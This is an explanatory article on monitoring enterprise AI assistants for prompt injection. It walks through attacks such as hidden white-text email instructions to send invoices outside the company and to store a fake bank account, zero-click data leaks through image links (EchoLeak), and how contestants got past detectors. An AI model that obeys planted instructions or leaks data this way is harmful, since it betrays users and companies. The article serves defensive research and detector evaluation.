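# Runtime monitoring of AI assistants for prompt-injection attacks, and its limits inside enterprises

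## What is prompt injection, and where can a monitor look for it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An attacker puts instructions somewhere in the text that the model processes, and the model follows them even though neither the user nor the software's operator intended them. The name dates from 2022.

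An assistant is a product, built on such a model, that answers requests and may read documents, call tools and keep memory. To call a tool, the model writes a structured request, such as one to search a mailbox, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, called the tool output. An assistant that works through a task in several such steps is called an agent. Memory is information that an assistant stores in one session and uses in later ones. Runtime monitoring means watching what goes into the model, what comes out, what the assistant does and what it stores, as it happens.

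### One stream of text

Before each response, the software around a language model combines everything the model will read into one long text: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the conversation so far, retrieved documents, tool outputs and entries from memory. The software splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model writes its response by predicting one token at a time. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that the model does not distinguish "data" from "instructions" and only predicts the next token.

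Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written site runs them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which put the user's entry in a slot that the database never interprets as a command. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), compares the two attacks because in both, data and instructions share a channel. David C accepts the comparison but thinks it is dangerous, because it suggests that a similar fix is coming for prompt injection. Language models have no such slot, and he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone with fewer privileges can induce to use its own privileges on their behalf.

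Developers use special markers to separate the system prompt, the user's words, the model's own reasoning and the output of tools. Training is supposed to teach the model to use tool output as information without following instructions in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well these markers determine the role that the model internally assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers of different roles and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then marked every line of a conversation about gardening as the user's. Style outweighed the markers, as lines written like the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%, compared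 with 2% for user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the measured role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the model identifies the speaker largely by the style of the text.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The attacker types a direct prompt injection into the assistant, whereas an indirect injection arrives in content that the assistant reads. Google (2025) lists emails, documents and calendar invitations as typical sources of indirect injections. Microsoft calls the indirect form a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA.

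Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. Using Bing's GPT-4 chat and their own test applications, Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker with no access to the assistant could steer it by planting text that the assistant was likely to read. The text could be on a web page retrieved by a search, in an email, or in something the user copied from the attacker's site. They also noted that an injection could persist after the session if the assistant saved it to memory.

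NIST points out that a third party mounts an indirect prompt injection attack, and that the user is often the victim. Watching users for suspicious behaviour therefore catches very few of these attacks. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an attack may be possible with no direct input from the user, in which case there would be no user message to monitor.

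A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce something that its developer's rules forbid. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people keep confusing this with prompt injection. NIST instead classifies jailbreaks as one kind of direct attack, and notes that indirect attackers use the same techniques. Willison's distinction is more useful for monitoring. A successful jailbreak tends to produce output that is objectionable on its face, but an attacker may use an injection to request something ordinary, such as forwarding an email, which is wrong only because the user never wanted it.

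### Seven places to look

Suppose Dana, who works in accounts, asks her company's assistant to summarise an email from a supplier. The visible part is about a late delivery, but below it, in white text on a white background, a passage tells any AI assistant to send the latest invoices to an outside address and to remember that the supplier has a new bank account. Dana can't see this passage, but the assistant receives the full text. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, describe a real attack with the same structure on the code-hosting site GitHub, where the project's maintainer and its agent read "two different documents". Concealment of this sort is common. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), which breaks down thirteen named incidents disclosed from 2024 to 2026, finds that much of the attackers' ingenuity went into getting the text to the model or keeping it hidden.

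Suppose that the assistant does everything the hidden passage asks. A monitor could look at seven points, in this order:

1. The user message. Dana's request is innocent and should set off no alarm. It still matters, because it is the best evidence of what she wanted, and every later step needs comparing with it.
2. The retrieved content. The email enters the model's input. The hidden passage appears here for the first time, and this is the last chance to catch it before the model processes it. Tool outputs, such as a web page or a database record, belong to this point too.
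3. The model output. Dana gets her summary, which may be perfectly accurate. In other attacks the output is the only trace. Microsoft described a scenario in March 2026 in which a finance analyst asks for a summary of a news article, and text concealed in the link slants the summary against its subject. The assistant calls no tool and no data leaves the company.
4. The tool call. The model requests an outgoing email with invoices attached. Software can inspect the recipient and the attachments before anything leaves, and nothing in a request for a summary calls for sending mail.
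5. The memory write. The assistant stores a note that the supplier's bank account has changed. This is memory poisoning: causing an assistant to store false or malicious content that influences later sessions. The note itself looks like any other business record.
6. The memory read. Three weeks later Dana asks for help with a payment, and the note joins the stream of text. The email is no longer there to arouse suspicion. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, point out that a stored rule can come back as trusted guidance although it came from an untrusted source. To notice this, a monitor needs the note's provenance, a record of where it came from.
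7. The audit log. This is a record of who used the assistant, when, and which resources it touched, often without the text of the conversation. An investigator might learn from it that Dana's assistant opened one email and sent another a few seconds later, and find nothing to explain why.

NIST describes how an agent feeds the result of each action back into the model as new input, so the middle points in this list recur at every step of a long task.

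A detector is a rule, classifier or model that scores a text or an action as a likely injection. A general language model prompted to give this verdict is called an LLM judge. A detector placed at the second point to scan every email cannot always identify an attack from the words alone. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." That sentence is material to report if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions. An email asking for the details of a share offering may be routine from a colleague and an attack from a stranger. A detector given neither the request nor the sender has no reliable way to distinguish these cases. One that examines each document separately can also miss an attack split across several documents, each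 harmless by itself.

### Blocking before the act, alerting after it

A monitor can block a suspected attack or only alert a security team to it. To block an attack, it can withhold Dana's email from the model, hold the outgoing message until she confirms it, or refuse to store the note. If it only sends an alert, the assistant carries on, and the security team finds out minutes or days later. NIST's guidance on direct attacks lists both approaches: systems that detect and cut off a harmful interaction, and logging that lets the operator respond afterwards.

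Only blocking keeps the invoices inside the company. But it adds a delay at every check, and each false alarm stops somebody's legitimate work, which pushes companies to block only when the detector's confidence is fairly high. An alerting monitor can run more slowly, so it can analyze the whole session or detect that forty colleagues received the same email. If it raises a false alarm, an analyst loses a few minutes, but Dana still gets her summary. By the time it raises a real one, the invoices have gone, though the team can still delete the false note before anyone pays into the wrong account.

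After-the-fact monitoring can also only examine what someone chose to log. Microsoft warns that without proper logging, attempts to get at sensitive information can go unnoticed. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool use. He adds that failed tool calls are worth checking because an attacker will probably need several tries, and a run of rejected calls may reveal the attack while the attacker is still developing it.

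### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a detector scans 100 emails, of which 10 contain an injection.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email with an injection | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless email | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real injections the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, here 8 of 17, or about 47%. Although the detector classifies 89 of the 100 emails correctly, most of its alarms are false.

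Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks, so a TPR means little unless the FPR at the same threshold is reported with it. Precision also depends on how common attacks are, and it falls steeply when they are rare.

The precision of a search for suspicious phrases can vary widely with the text searched. Nakibly and Babo matched 3,721 phrases against a month of public text on GitHub. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by the repositories' owners, 123 candidates remained. Of these, 116 were false positives, for a precision of about 6%: ordinary English such as "return exactly", security reports quoting attacks, and tests of injection detectors. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*,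 used a comparable list of 3,963 phrases on web pages and server responses, and confirmed 15,387 of 31,206 matches, or 49%. Programmers often discuss prompt injection on GitHub, which probably explains much of the gap. Neither search gives a TPR, because nobody knows how many injections used other words.

### Closed environments

Those researchers could count injections because the text was public, but most of what a company's assistant reads is private. A closed environment is a deployment whose conversations outsiders cannot inspect. A company may have a private area within a vendor's service, where its mail and chats sit on the vendor's machines but are shut off from other customers and the public. Or it may run the whole system on its own isolated network, so that the traffic does not reach the vendor either.

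Most published figures on how common attacks are come from public sources. In April 2026 Google reported that malicious injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of websites, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google chose to search the public web because it is "particularly easy to observe". The archive omits pages behind a login. Khodayari and colleagues, who relied mainly on the same archive, list this as a limitation and note that personalised agents, such as those in customer support, often work on pages like these. On GitHub, Nakibly and Babo found 43 attacks in 142.7 million public issues, pull requests and comments, about one in 3.3 million.

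We can't assume that GitHub's rate holds for Dana's mailbox. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden injections in about 1% of 196,682 résumés. It defined injection broadly, and over 90% of the hidden passages contained only data, such as lists of skills, with no instructions. At most about one résumé in a thousand contained explicit instructions, so the rate could still be thousands of times higher than GitHub's. Job applicants have an obvious motive and good reason to expect that a machine will read their résumés. The researchers could measure this only because hireEZ, a recruiting-software firm with an author on the paper, supplied résumés from its production systems.

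A count of planted text also leaves out how often agents obey it. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks offline against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. A replay measures what a model does with the text, but finding out whether a particular company's agent obeyed the instruction when it arrived requires that company's records, if they exist, because the agent has its own filters and permissions.

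## How well do detectors recognise injected instructions in what an assistant reads?

Software that scans the supplier's email before Dana's assistant summarises it can examine the attacker's exact words. The simplest detectors need only the text. Others also use the user's request, the action the agent is about to take, or the model's internal activity as it reads. A company that rents its model from a vendor can't always access that internal activity.

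### Pattern rules and small classifiers

A pattern rule compares incoming text with a list of known phrases and raises an alarm on a match. It needs no model and takes very little compute, and the operator can see which phrase triggered the alarm. But ordinary writing contains many of the same phrases, as the GitHub searches showed, and a fixed list misses any attack that uses none of its phrases.

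*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to attack an email assistant. In the second phase, the organisers used a more flexible rule, which blocked any sentence whose embedding was too close to that of a sentence from a first-phase attack. An embedding is a list of numbers that puts texts of similar meaning close together. The organisers set a separate distance limit for each blocklisted sentence, using a language model's paraphrases of the old attacks. They strengthened several other defences at the same time, so the results don't isolate the blocklist's effect.

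A trained classifier learns from examples instead. The developer trains a small language model, often from the DeBERTa family, on harmless and malicious texts to score, from 0 to 1, how likely a text is to be an attack. Like a pattern rule, the classifier needs only the text, and a company can run it on its own hardware.

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a widely used example. It comes in two sizes, labelled 86M and 22M for their millions of parameters. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation, the classifier takes a plain string and labels it "benign" or "malicious", so it has no separate input for the user's request. It reads at most 512 tokens at a time. Meta advises developers to split longer texts and scan the pieces in parallel, though each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm. On a data-centre chip, the larger version takes about 92 milliseconds per piece and the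 smaller one 19.

Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, defines text as "malicious" only if it explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as "too broad to be useful". Under the new definition, a polite emailed request to forward invoices is benign, even if an attacker wrote it for the assistant to find.

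Meta's own test of the two versions shows that detectors with similar AUCs can catch very different shares of attacks at a low FPR. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On English jailbreaks, the first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 but caught only 21.2% of attacks at a threshold that kept the FPR to 1%. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had an AUC of 0.998 and caught 97.5% at the same FPR. AUC covers every possible threshold, including many that would produce more false alarms than a company could handle.

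Small classifiers also learn shortcuts. *InjecGuard* (2024) shows that the first Prompt Guard and a popular detector from the security firm ProtectAI both classified a harmless sentence containing the word "ignore" as malicious. The paper calls this over-defence and introduces NotInject, a test set of harmless texts containing words common in attacks. The paper's own detector, now called PIGuard, is supposed to avoid the shortcut.

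### Language models as judges

An LLM judge needs no special training, because a large general model already has some idea of what an injection looks like. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, use one to clean tool outputs before the agent reads them:

1. The software sends the tool output to the judge and asks whether it contains a prompt injection.
2. If the answer is yes, the judge copies out the injected text.
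3. The software looks for that text in the original. Judges often change spaces or punctuation when they copy, so the search accepts any characters between the words as long as the words match in order.
4. The software deletes the passage and gives the rest to the agent.

Dana would therefore still get her summary of the late delivery. The method needs the text and access to a capable model, but if a vendor hosts that model, the vendor also receives everything the assistant reads.

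Shi and colleagues tested detection on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates agents for banking, travel, office work and team chat. GPT-4.1, used as the judge, flagged 0.56% of harmless tool outputs and missed 0.13% of injected ones. An undefended agent running on the same model carried out the attacker's task in 54.5% of cases, where a case counted if any of four wordings of the attack worked. So a model that follows injected instructions while doing another task can still recognise them when detection is its only task.

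Detection accuracy depends heavily on which model is used as the judge. GPT-3.5 flagged 11.2% of harmless outputs and missed 15.7% of injected ones. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest open model tested, flagged 62.6% of harmless outputs when it answered directly, and missed 75.7% of attacks when it reasoned first. At 32 billion parameters, both error rates were close to zero. The wording of the judge's instructions also affects accuracy, at least for weak judges. GPT-3.5 did not recognise the term "prompt injection", and the figures above are for instructions that defined it. Without the definition, it missed 60.2% of attacks but flagged only 0.06% of harmless outputs.

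In an independent test, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026, *AgentWatcher*) got much weaker results for PromptArmor. It cut the attack success rate only from 22% to 14% on AgentDojo, and from 86% to 85% when the task was to summarise long government reports. A weaker judge model might explain part of the gap, since the results of Shi and colleagues vary considerably from model to model. Length also seems to matter, since PIGuard and Prompt Guard did little to stop attacks in the long reports either.

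A judge can also take the user's request into account, which should help with ambiguous sentences such as "Send the completed report to the address below". Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, built two simple judges of this kind from open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each received the request and one tool output, and had to answer whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. Liu took the score from the probabilities that the model assigned to its first word:

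score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

This turns a yes-or-no answer into a number with an adjustable threshold, but it requires a model that exposes those probabilities.

### Finding the passage that led to an action

An agent that has worked for an hour may have read hundreds of pages, most of them irrelevant to its next action. AgentWatcher, a system by Wang, Zou and colleagues, waits until the agent proposes an action and then looks for the text that led to it.

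The software uses attention weights, which measure how strongly a language model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. It gives a model the user's request, everything the agent has retrieved and the proposed action. For each retrieved token, it averages the attention weights from the action's tokens across all the parts of the model that compute attention. It then finds the 10 consecutive tokens with the highest average and keeps them, along with the 150 tokens before them and the 50 after, to avoid cutting an instruction in half. It does this three times, which leaves at most 630 tokens.

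A second model reads these excerpts along with the request, the proposed action and written rules. Under one rule, instructions needed for the user's task do not count as injections. The model gives a short reason and a verdict, and an operator can read the reason and change the rules.

Vendors of closed models generally don't expose attention weights, so Wang, Zou and colleagues computed them with a separate open model, Llama-3.1-8B. The method worked for agents running on GPT, Claude and Gemini models. On AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 73% to 71%.

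Finding the right passage may not account for most of that improvement. When the researchers skipped this step and gave the second model the whole text, AgentDojo attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. The step helped more on some of the longer texts, such as those in a code-writing test, where it reduced one attack's success rate from 10% to 3%. Each check took 8.2 seconds on a data-centre chip, so the researchers recommend running it only before risky actions, such as executing shell commands or using credentials.

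### Reading the model's activations

The remaining detectors examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, developed at Microsoft, the aim is to notice when a document changes what the model takes its task to be. The software gives the model the user's request alone and records the activations at the last token. It then gives the model the request together with the document, records them again, and subtracts:

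change = activations(request + document) − activations(request)

Logistic regression, a simple classifier, learns to separate the changes that clean documents cause from those caused by documents with planted instructions. Its training data included ordinary planted tasks, such as trivia questions, but no attacks. On test data that included jailbreaks and malicious instructions, its AUC was at least 0.99 for all six open models tested.

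Detection hardly suffered when the planted question was about the same paragraph as the user's own, so the classifier was picking up more than a change of subject. In one small model, activations from a later layer also distinguished a question put to the model as an instruction from the same question occurring naturally in the text, with an AUC of 0.997. The activations changed by a similar amount whether or not the model went on to obey, so an alarm indicates that the model registered an instruction but doesn't show whether the attack worked.

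On a harder private set of about 13,000 examples, with long documents, code and several languages, TaskTracker's AUC fell to 0.934, but retraining it on similar data raised this to 0.989. Microsoft's commercial text classifier, Prompt Shields, reached 0.959 after training on similar data, and the first Prompt Guard reached 0.728. As Meta's figures showed, a company can't work out from an AUC how many attacks it would catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

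TaskTracker needs a model whose activations the operator can read, which in practice means an open model or the vendor's cooperation. The open model can be different from the one that runs the assistant. In the LLMail-Inject contest, TaskTracker used Microsoft's open Phi models to read emails even where the assistant used GPT-4o-mini. In that setup, it measures how Phi reacts to an email, which is useful only as far as Phi and GPT-4o-mini respond to the same instructions.

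*PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's activations to protect agents with a narrow purpose, such as giving recipes. It compares the activations for 30 permitted and 30 forbidden requests, and treats the average difference as a direction that represents breaking the agent's rules. It then measures how far a new request's activations point in that direction. In the main tests it missed under 1% of attacks, flagged between 0.3% and 2.7% of harmless requests, and took about a tenth of a second per check. On the same tests, Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms but missed up to 98.7% of one type of attack. However, the attacker in these experiments was the user, who typed forbidden requests directly. The tests don't show whether the same signal would appear when the user's request is permitted and the forbidden one is inside an email.

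### Fifteen detectors on the same tool outputs

Most of these results come from the detectors' own developers, who each used their own data and thresholds. In October 2026, Liu published a comparison of fifteen downloadable detectors and the two judges described above, which tested whether a good benchmark score predicts how a detector will behave inside an agent.

Liu needed tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. AgentDojo supplies the sequence of tool calls that solves each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and with no attack in the simulated data, which produced 339 harmless outputs from 97 tasks. The same procedure on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents for a shop and an airline, produced 1,533 harmless ones from 675 tasks.

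To produce the injected outputs, Liu placed AgentDojo's own attacks wherever the benchmark lets an attacker write, then ran the same calls again. Liu labelled an output as injected if it differed from its clean counterpart, and as harmless otherwise. Liu had first tried searching for the attack text, but AgentDojo changes line breaks when it formats its outputs, so the search labelled every output carrying one of the attacks as harmless. The main AgentDojo set contained 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs.

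τ-bench has no attacks of its own. Liu added 62 published ones, from a collection called InjecAgent, to product names, which a marketplace seller might plausibly control, and obtained 584 injected outputs. The third set came from BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code advice with attacks inserted into them.

The first two columns of figures below use each detector's default threshold. A task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of its harmless outputs, because the software would then drop the output or halt the agent. The last three columns give the TPR with the threshold set for an FPR of 1%. Liu chose this low rate because harmless outputs far outnumber injected ones in real use.

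| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged (%) | AgentDojo tasks stopped (%) | AgentDojo attacks caught (%) | τ-bench attacks caught (%) | BIPIA attacks caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 3.1 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 17.5 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
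| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9 | 3.1 | 61.1 | 21.9 | 4.6 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.9 | 60.8 | 31.7 |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | – | – | 57.4 | 54.3 | 14.9 |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | – | – | 55.3 | 78.3 | 8.3 |
| TestSavant-L | 3.2 | 10.3 | 27.8 | 24.5 | 16.3 |
| JasperLS | 78.5 | 97.9 | 23.4 | 18.7 | 4.9 |
| Sentinel v2 | 2.1 | 7.2 | 20.8 | 68.7 | 20.2 |
| Sheltron | 10.6 | 28.9 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
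| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9 | 53.6 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 36.0 |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 12.1 | 34.0 | 7.6 | 30.1 | 1.4 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5 | 12.4 | 0.7 | 23.3 | 0.4 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |

ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. Because a task usually needs several tool calls, that rate would stop 69.1% of tasks with no attacker involved. Shi and colleagues had measured a similar rate, 28.4%, for a ProtectAI detector on the same benchmark. PIGuard was hardly better, although it was designed to reduce false alarms. It gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a message confirming a password change.

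ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 66.9% of the harmless outputs on τ-bench, so a trial on ordinary documents would not have revealed the problem. Formatting causes many of these false alarms. AgentDojo presents its data as labelled fields, and when Liu removed the labels, PIGuard's false-alarm rate in the main set fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no change in the attacks it caught. Sheltron accepts a tag describing where its input comes from. When Liu changed the tag from "other" to "tool result", its false-alarm rate on τ-bench fell from 85.6% to 4.4%.

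But even with the labels removed, weak detectors still performed poorly at a 1% false-positive rate, where PIGuard caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo attacks. Such detectors can look much better at their default thresholds, which may allow more false positives. At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2 caught 58.6% of AgentDojo attacks but also flagged a fifth of the harmless outputs in the same set. When Liu held the false-positive rate to 1%, it caught 0.5% of the attacks.

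Detectors' rankings for catching attacks also differed between benchmarks. PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on BIPIA, more than any other detector, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.01 for BIPIA and AgentDojo, and only 0.28 even for the two agent benchmarks, which could be due to chance. Prismor did well on AgentDojo and badly on τ-bench, while Sheltron did the reverse. The ranking by false alarms was more stable, with a τ of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks, so a company can learn more from a small trial of false alarms than from a published detection score.

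The large gaps are more reliable than the exact percentages. Liu set each threshold on the same harmless outputs used to measure the detector, an advantage no company would have. One per cent of 585 outputs is only five or six, so a few unusual ones can move the threshold a long way. For the Llama judge on AgentDojo, the 95% interval runs from 27% to 75%. All the attacks came from published collections, and attackers who adapt to a detector lower its catch rate.

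Liu's judges appear much worse than PromptArmor with GPT-4.1, which missed 0.13% of attacks, but they were far less capable models and had to answer with their first word. In the PromptArmor experiments, Qwen3-8B, which is similar in size to Liu's judges, missed 26.6% of attacks without reasoning and 15.8% with it. Liu's comparison is therefore weak evidence about the best judges available in late 2026, which are also the most expensive to run on every tool output.

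### What the training data explains

PIGuard's training data is public, so Liu could check it for overlap with the benchmarks. It contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs (emails, tables and code answers), some with attacks and some without. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and PIGuard's training data included none of the test half, so its 95.1% score did not come from having seen the test attacks. But both halves come from the same source and appear in the same kinds of document, so the score shows that PIGuard detects BIPIA's attacks well and does not show that it detects injections well in general.

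In one test, PIGuard was no better at catching attacks whose wording it had seen in training. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts instead of text inside a tool output. When Liu hid all 62 in τ-bench product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack it had seen and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine.

By contrast, Liu found no attack text from any of the three benchmarks in the five public datasets in Horizon-Labs' training mix that contain injections in documents or tool responses. Horizon-Labs still came first on both agent benchmarks. Its training data shared their input format, which was structured tool output with instructions planted in it.

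Liu concludes from this that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs in form. The explanation fits the results, and it gives companies a sensible reason to choose a detector whose training data resembles what their agent reads. However, the explanation rests on only two detectors, because too little is published about the other thirteen to check them. The search could find only exact copies, so it may have missed paraphrased attacks.

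Prompt Guard 2 caught more than half of the attacks on both agent benchmarks with almost no false alarms, although its model card mentions no training on agent data. One likely reason is that AgentDojo's attacks contain explicit instructions to drop or postpone the model's task, which is close to Meta's definition of "malicious". BIPIA's attacks are less explicit, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 10.4% of them. Liu gives a similar explanation for Prismor, whose training data consisted of prompts.

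### Goals that detectors miss

Every attack in AgentDojo instructs the agent to take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA covers a wider range of attacks, so it can reveal what detectors miss. Its text attacks fall into three groups. Task-irrelevant attacks instruct the assistant to do an unrelated, harmless job. Task-relevant attacks change how the assistant answers the user's own question, for example by making it reverse the text. Targeted attacks have a more specific aim. Two further groups cover attacks in code.

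Task-irrelevant attacks were the hardest to detect. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA data, caught 93% of them at a 1% false positive rate. The first Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other detector caught more than 20%. An unrelated, harmless request contains nothing that looks dangerous, so a detector has to recognise that the text is an instruction to the model.

Other gaps varied with the detector. Sheltron caught 87% of task-relevant and 88% of targeted attacks but only 16% of one group of code attacks. The Qwen judge caught 69% and 61% of the two code groups but only 1% of task-relevant attacks. The 1% figure is worrying for an assistant that mostly summarises, because an injection that slants a summary, like a task-relevant attack, changes the answer without asking for any new action. The judge's instructions may partly explain the low rate, since they asked about actions and tasks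 the user hadn't requested. Liu tested only that wording.

Giving a detector the user's request did not always improve its results. Sheltron has an input slot for the user's goal, and when Liu filled it in, Sheltron's AUC on AgentDojo rose from 0.86 to 0.91. But at a 1% false positive rate, it caught 9.0% of attacks instead of 20.1%, and at the default threshold its false alarms on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use of the slot, so the classifier may never have been trained with it filled in. The judges made better use of the request, probably because a general model can at least interpret the question.

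### Determined attackers and real email

The LLMail-Inject contest tested detectors against people who were trying to beat them. Over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants sent 461,640 emails to a simulated assistant to try to make it send a message its user hadn't requested. They knew which defences they faced and learned after each attempt how far it had got. An attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the detector let it through and the assistant sent the right message to the right address. Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions succeeded.

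The organisers later ran their detectors again on the 25,323 first-phase emails that had made the assistant call its sending tool. Microsoft's text classifier caught 60% of them, and an updated version caught 68%. TaskTracker caught between 76% and 95%, depending on which open model it read. An LLM judge caught 99.4%. Many of the successful emails read like normal requests between colleagues, which helps explain why the text classifier caught the fewest. Teams that eventually got past the judge needed 506 attempts on average, compared with 89 for the classifier.

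The gap between the detectors widened with the harder attacks of the second phase. The updated classifier caught 49% of them, the judge 96.5%, and the best version of TaskTracker 99.8%. Evading a detector also seems to have made an attack less effective. In the first phase, about 19% of the emails that a detector flagged made the assistant call the sending tool, compared with 4% of those that went undetected.

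A detector must catch attacks without flagging harmless emails, but the contest's harmless emails were short and synthetic. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore ran the same defences on 1,000 real emails from Enron, the American energy company whose staff mail became a public research collection. These emails are longer and messier, with forwarded threads, signatures and everyday instructions such as "please send the report".

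The text classifier flagged none of the harmless emails. The two versions of TaskTracker flagged 4.0% and 5.7%, and the judge flagged 5.0%, although it had raised no false alarms on the synthetic emails. When the organisers combined all four detectors and counted an alarm from any of them, the share of harmless emails flagged rose to 10%, which they consider too high for real use without further adjustment. The four separate rates add up to 14.7%, so the detectors' false alarms partly overlapped.

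Adding the other three detectors to the judge raised detection of first-phase attacks from 99.4% to 99.8% and doubled the false alarms on real mail. The comparison is rough, because the detection figures come from the later rerun and may not use the same thresholds. The full stack may help more against a determined attacker, since no second-phase submission got past all the defences together when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini.

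## What can an assistant's answers and actions reveal?

If the detector lets the supplier's email through, a monitor can still check what Dana's assistant writes back and what it tries to do. The monitor only has to recognise the injection's effects, not the injection itself.

### Filtering the answer

An output filter checks the model's answer before it appears on the user's screen. The most familiar kind searches for sensitive data. Pattern rules can match passwords, access keys and card numbers, which have regular formats, and a classifier can look for names or medical details. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recommends such a scanner, along with flagging unusually long answers to short questions and strings of random-looking characters, which may be encoded data. In a company, though, confidential answers are normal. Dana is entitled to ask about invoices, and a filter that flagged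 invoice details would interrupt her all day. The filter's rules need to account for where the text will go as well as what it contains.

Links and images in an assistant's answer are a common way for data to leak. A web address can carry extra text after the site's name, and whoever runs the site receives that text with each request. If an attacker gets the assistant to write a link whose address contains confidential data, the data is sent to the site when the user clicks. Images are more dangerous because many chat windows load them automatically.

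*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw, revealed in February 2024, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office and email software. A malicious email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon had a similar problem with Amazon Q, its assistant for businesses, and stopped displaying links. A less drastic filter allows only links to approved domains. Reddy and Gujral advise following any redirects first to find out where a link leads.

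An operator can also plant a canary, a random string that appears nowhere else, in the system prompt or a decoy document. If the string turns up in an answer or an outgoing address, protected text has almost certainly leaked. But a canary detects only leaks that include it. It misses a leak if the model paraphrases the document, and it can't detect a leak of Dana's invoices unless somebody added a canary to them.

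### EchoLeak: a leak without a click

In January 2025, the security firm Aim Security privately reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it named EchoLeak. It has the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Reddy and Gujral, who worked from public accounts and did not reproduce the attack, describe this sequence:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant.
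2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and writes an answer containing an image, whose address includes confidential data.
4. The chat window loads the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker.

The employee had to use Copilot for the attack to work, but did not have to click on anything.

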